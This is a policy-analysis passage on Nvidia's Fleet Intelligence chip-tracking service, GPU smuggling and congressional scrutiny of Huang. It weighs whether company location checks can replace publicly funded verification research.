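The timing suggests that political pressure determined when Nvidia acted. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, and the announcement came the day before House members questioned him in private. But the company may have started earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report from early November that cloud providers had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

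Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service uses a small open-source program on the customer's servers to read data about the chips and send it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin can also provide a cryptographic attestation that the hardware is genuine. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so for a rack of H100s the service would offer weaker evidence than a signed ping.

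Press accounts differ on what Nvidia can see through its chip-tracking service. TechCrunch, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reported that the service does not give data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own. World Journal's Chinese-language report *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes a tool that customers use to produce proof of compliance. The accounts are compatible if Nvidia hosts the data but leaves reporting to the customer, in which case a customer who wanted to hide a diversion would control the evidence.

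Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how auditors will check a chip's location, according to TecnoAndroid. If the service infers a server's location from its internet address, a customer could route the connection through another country. A timed, signed reply would be much harder to fake. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

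The service covers more than 100,000 chips. CSET's interview cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, so there may be fewer monitored chips than smuggled ones. The monitored chips also belong mostly to customers who chose to install the service, and few of them are likely to be smugglers.

Two recent cases show what the requirement would have to detect. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai had been shipped by Gigabyte to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. According to The Korea Times, Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. Refusing further sales punishes the buyer but does not recover chips that are already gone.

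### Whether company action replaces public research

Nvidia has taken over much of the work on ordinary location checks that a small public program would have done. It has the engineers, the customers and a tool in use, Fleet Intelligence, so a government project to build a rival system would now be hard to justify. Governments would do more good by paying outsiders to attack Fleet Intelligence and publish what they find, and by developing checks for chips from AMD and other designers, which Nvidia has no reason to cover.

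Nvidia CEO Huang told the Senate committee that no single company could stop smuggling and that industry and government had to work together, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

None of the measures Nvidia announced would fund the harder mechanisms. A chipmaker has commercial reasons to show that its customers' chips are where they should be, because that helps it keep its export markets. It has much less reason to build an enclosure that keeps out the customer who bought the chip, or a processor that proves to a foreign government what the customer has been computing. Some of the technology will be developed anyway because AI companies want to protect their models from theft, but that protection is mainly meant to keep outsiders away from the owner's data, not to stop the owner from lying about what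 the chips compute.

Nvidia is asking cloud providers for assurances that restricted companies will not use their chips over the internet, according to a CNBC report that World Journal summarizes. These assurances are documents, like the records BIS already relies on, and a service that reports a chip's location cannot check whether they are true. Workload verification might be able to, if someone paid to develop it.

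Nvidia's tool could also make a public program less likely. Reuters suggested that the new requirement could help address some lawmakers' concerns, and if Congress considers smuggling under control, it has less reason to fund anything more ambitious. But the scandal could equally make a public program more likely. Senator Scott opened the hearing by asking whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such oversight would need evidence from outside the company, and BIS has no laboratory of its own to produce it.
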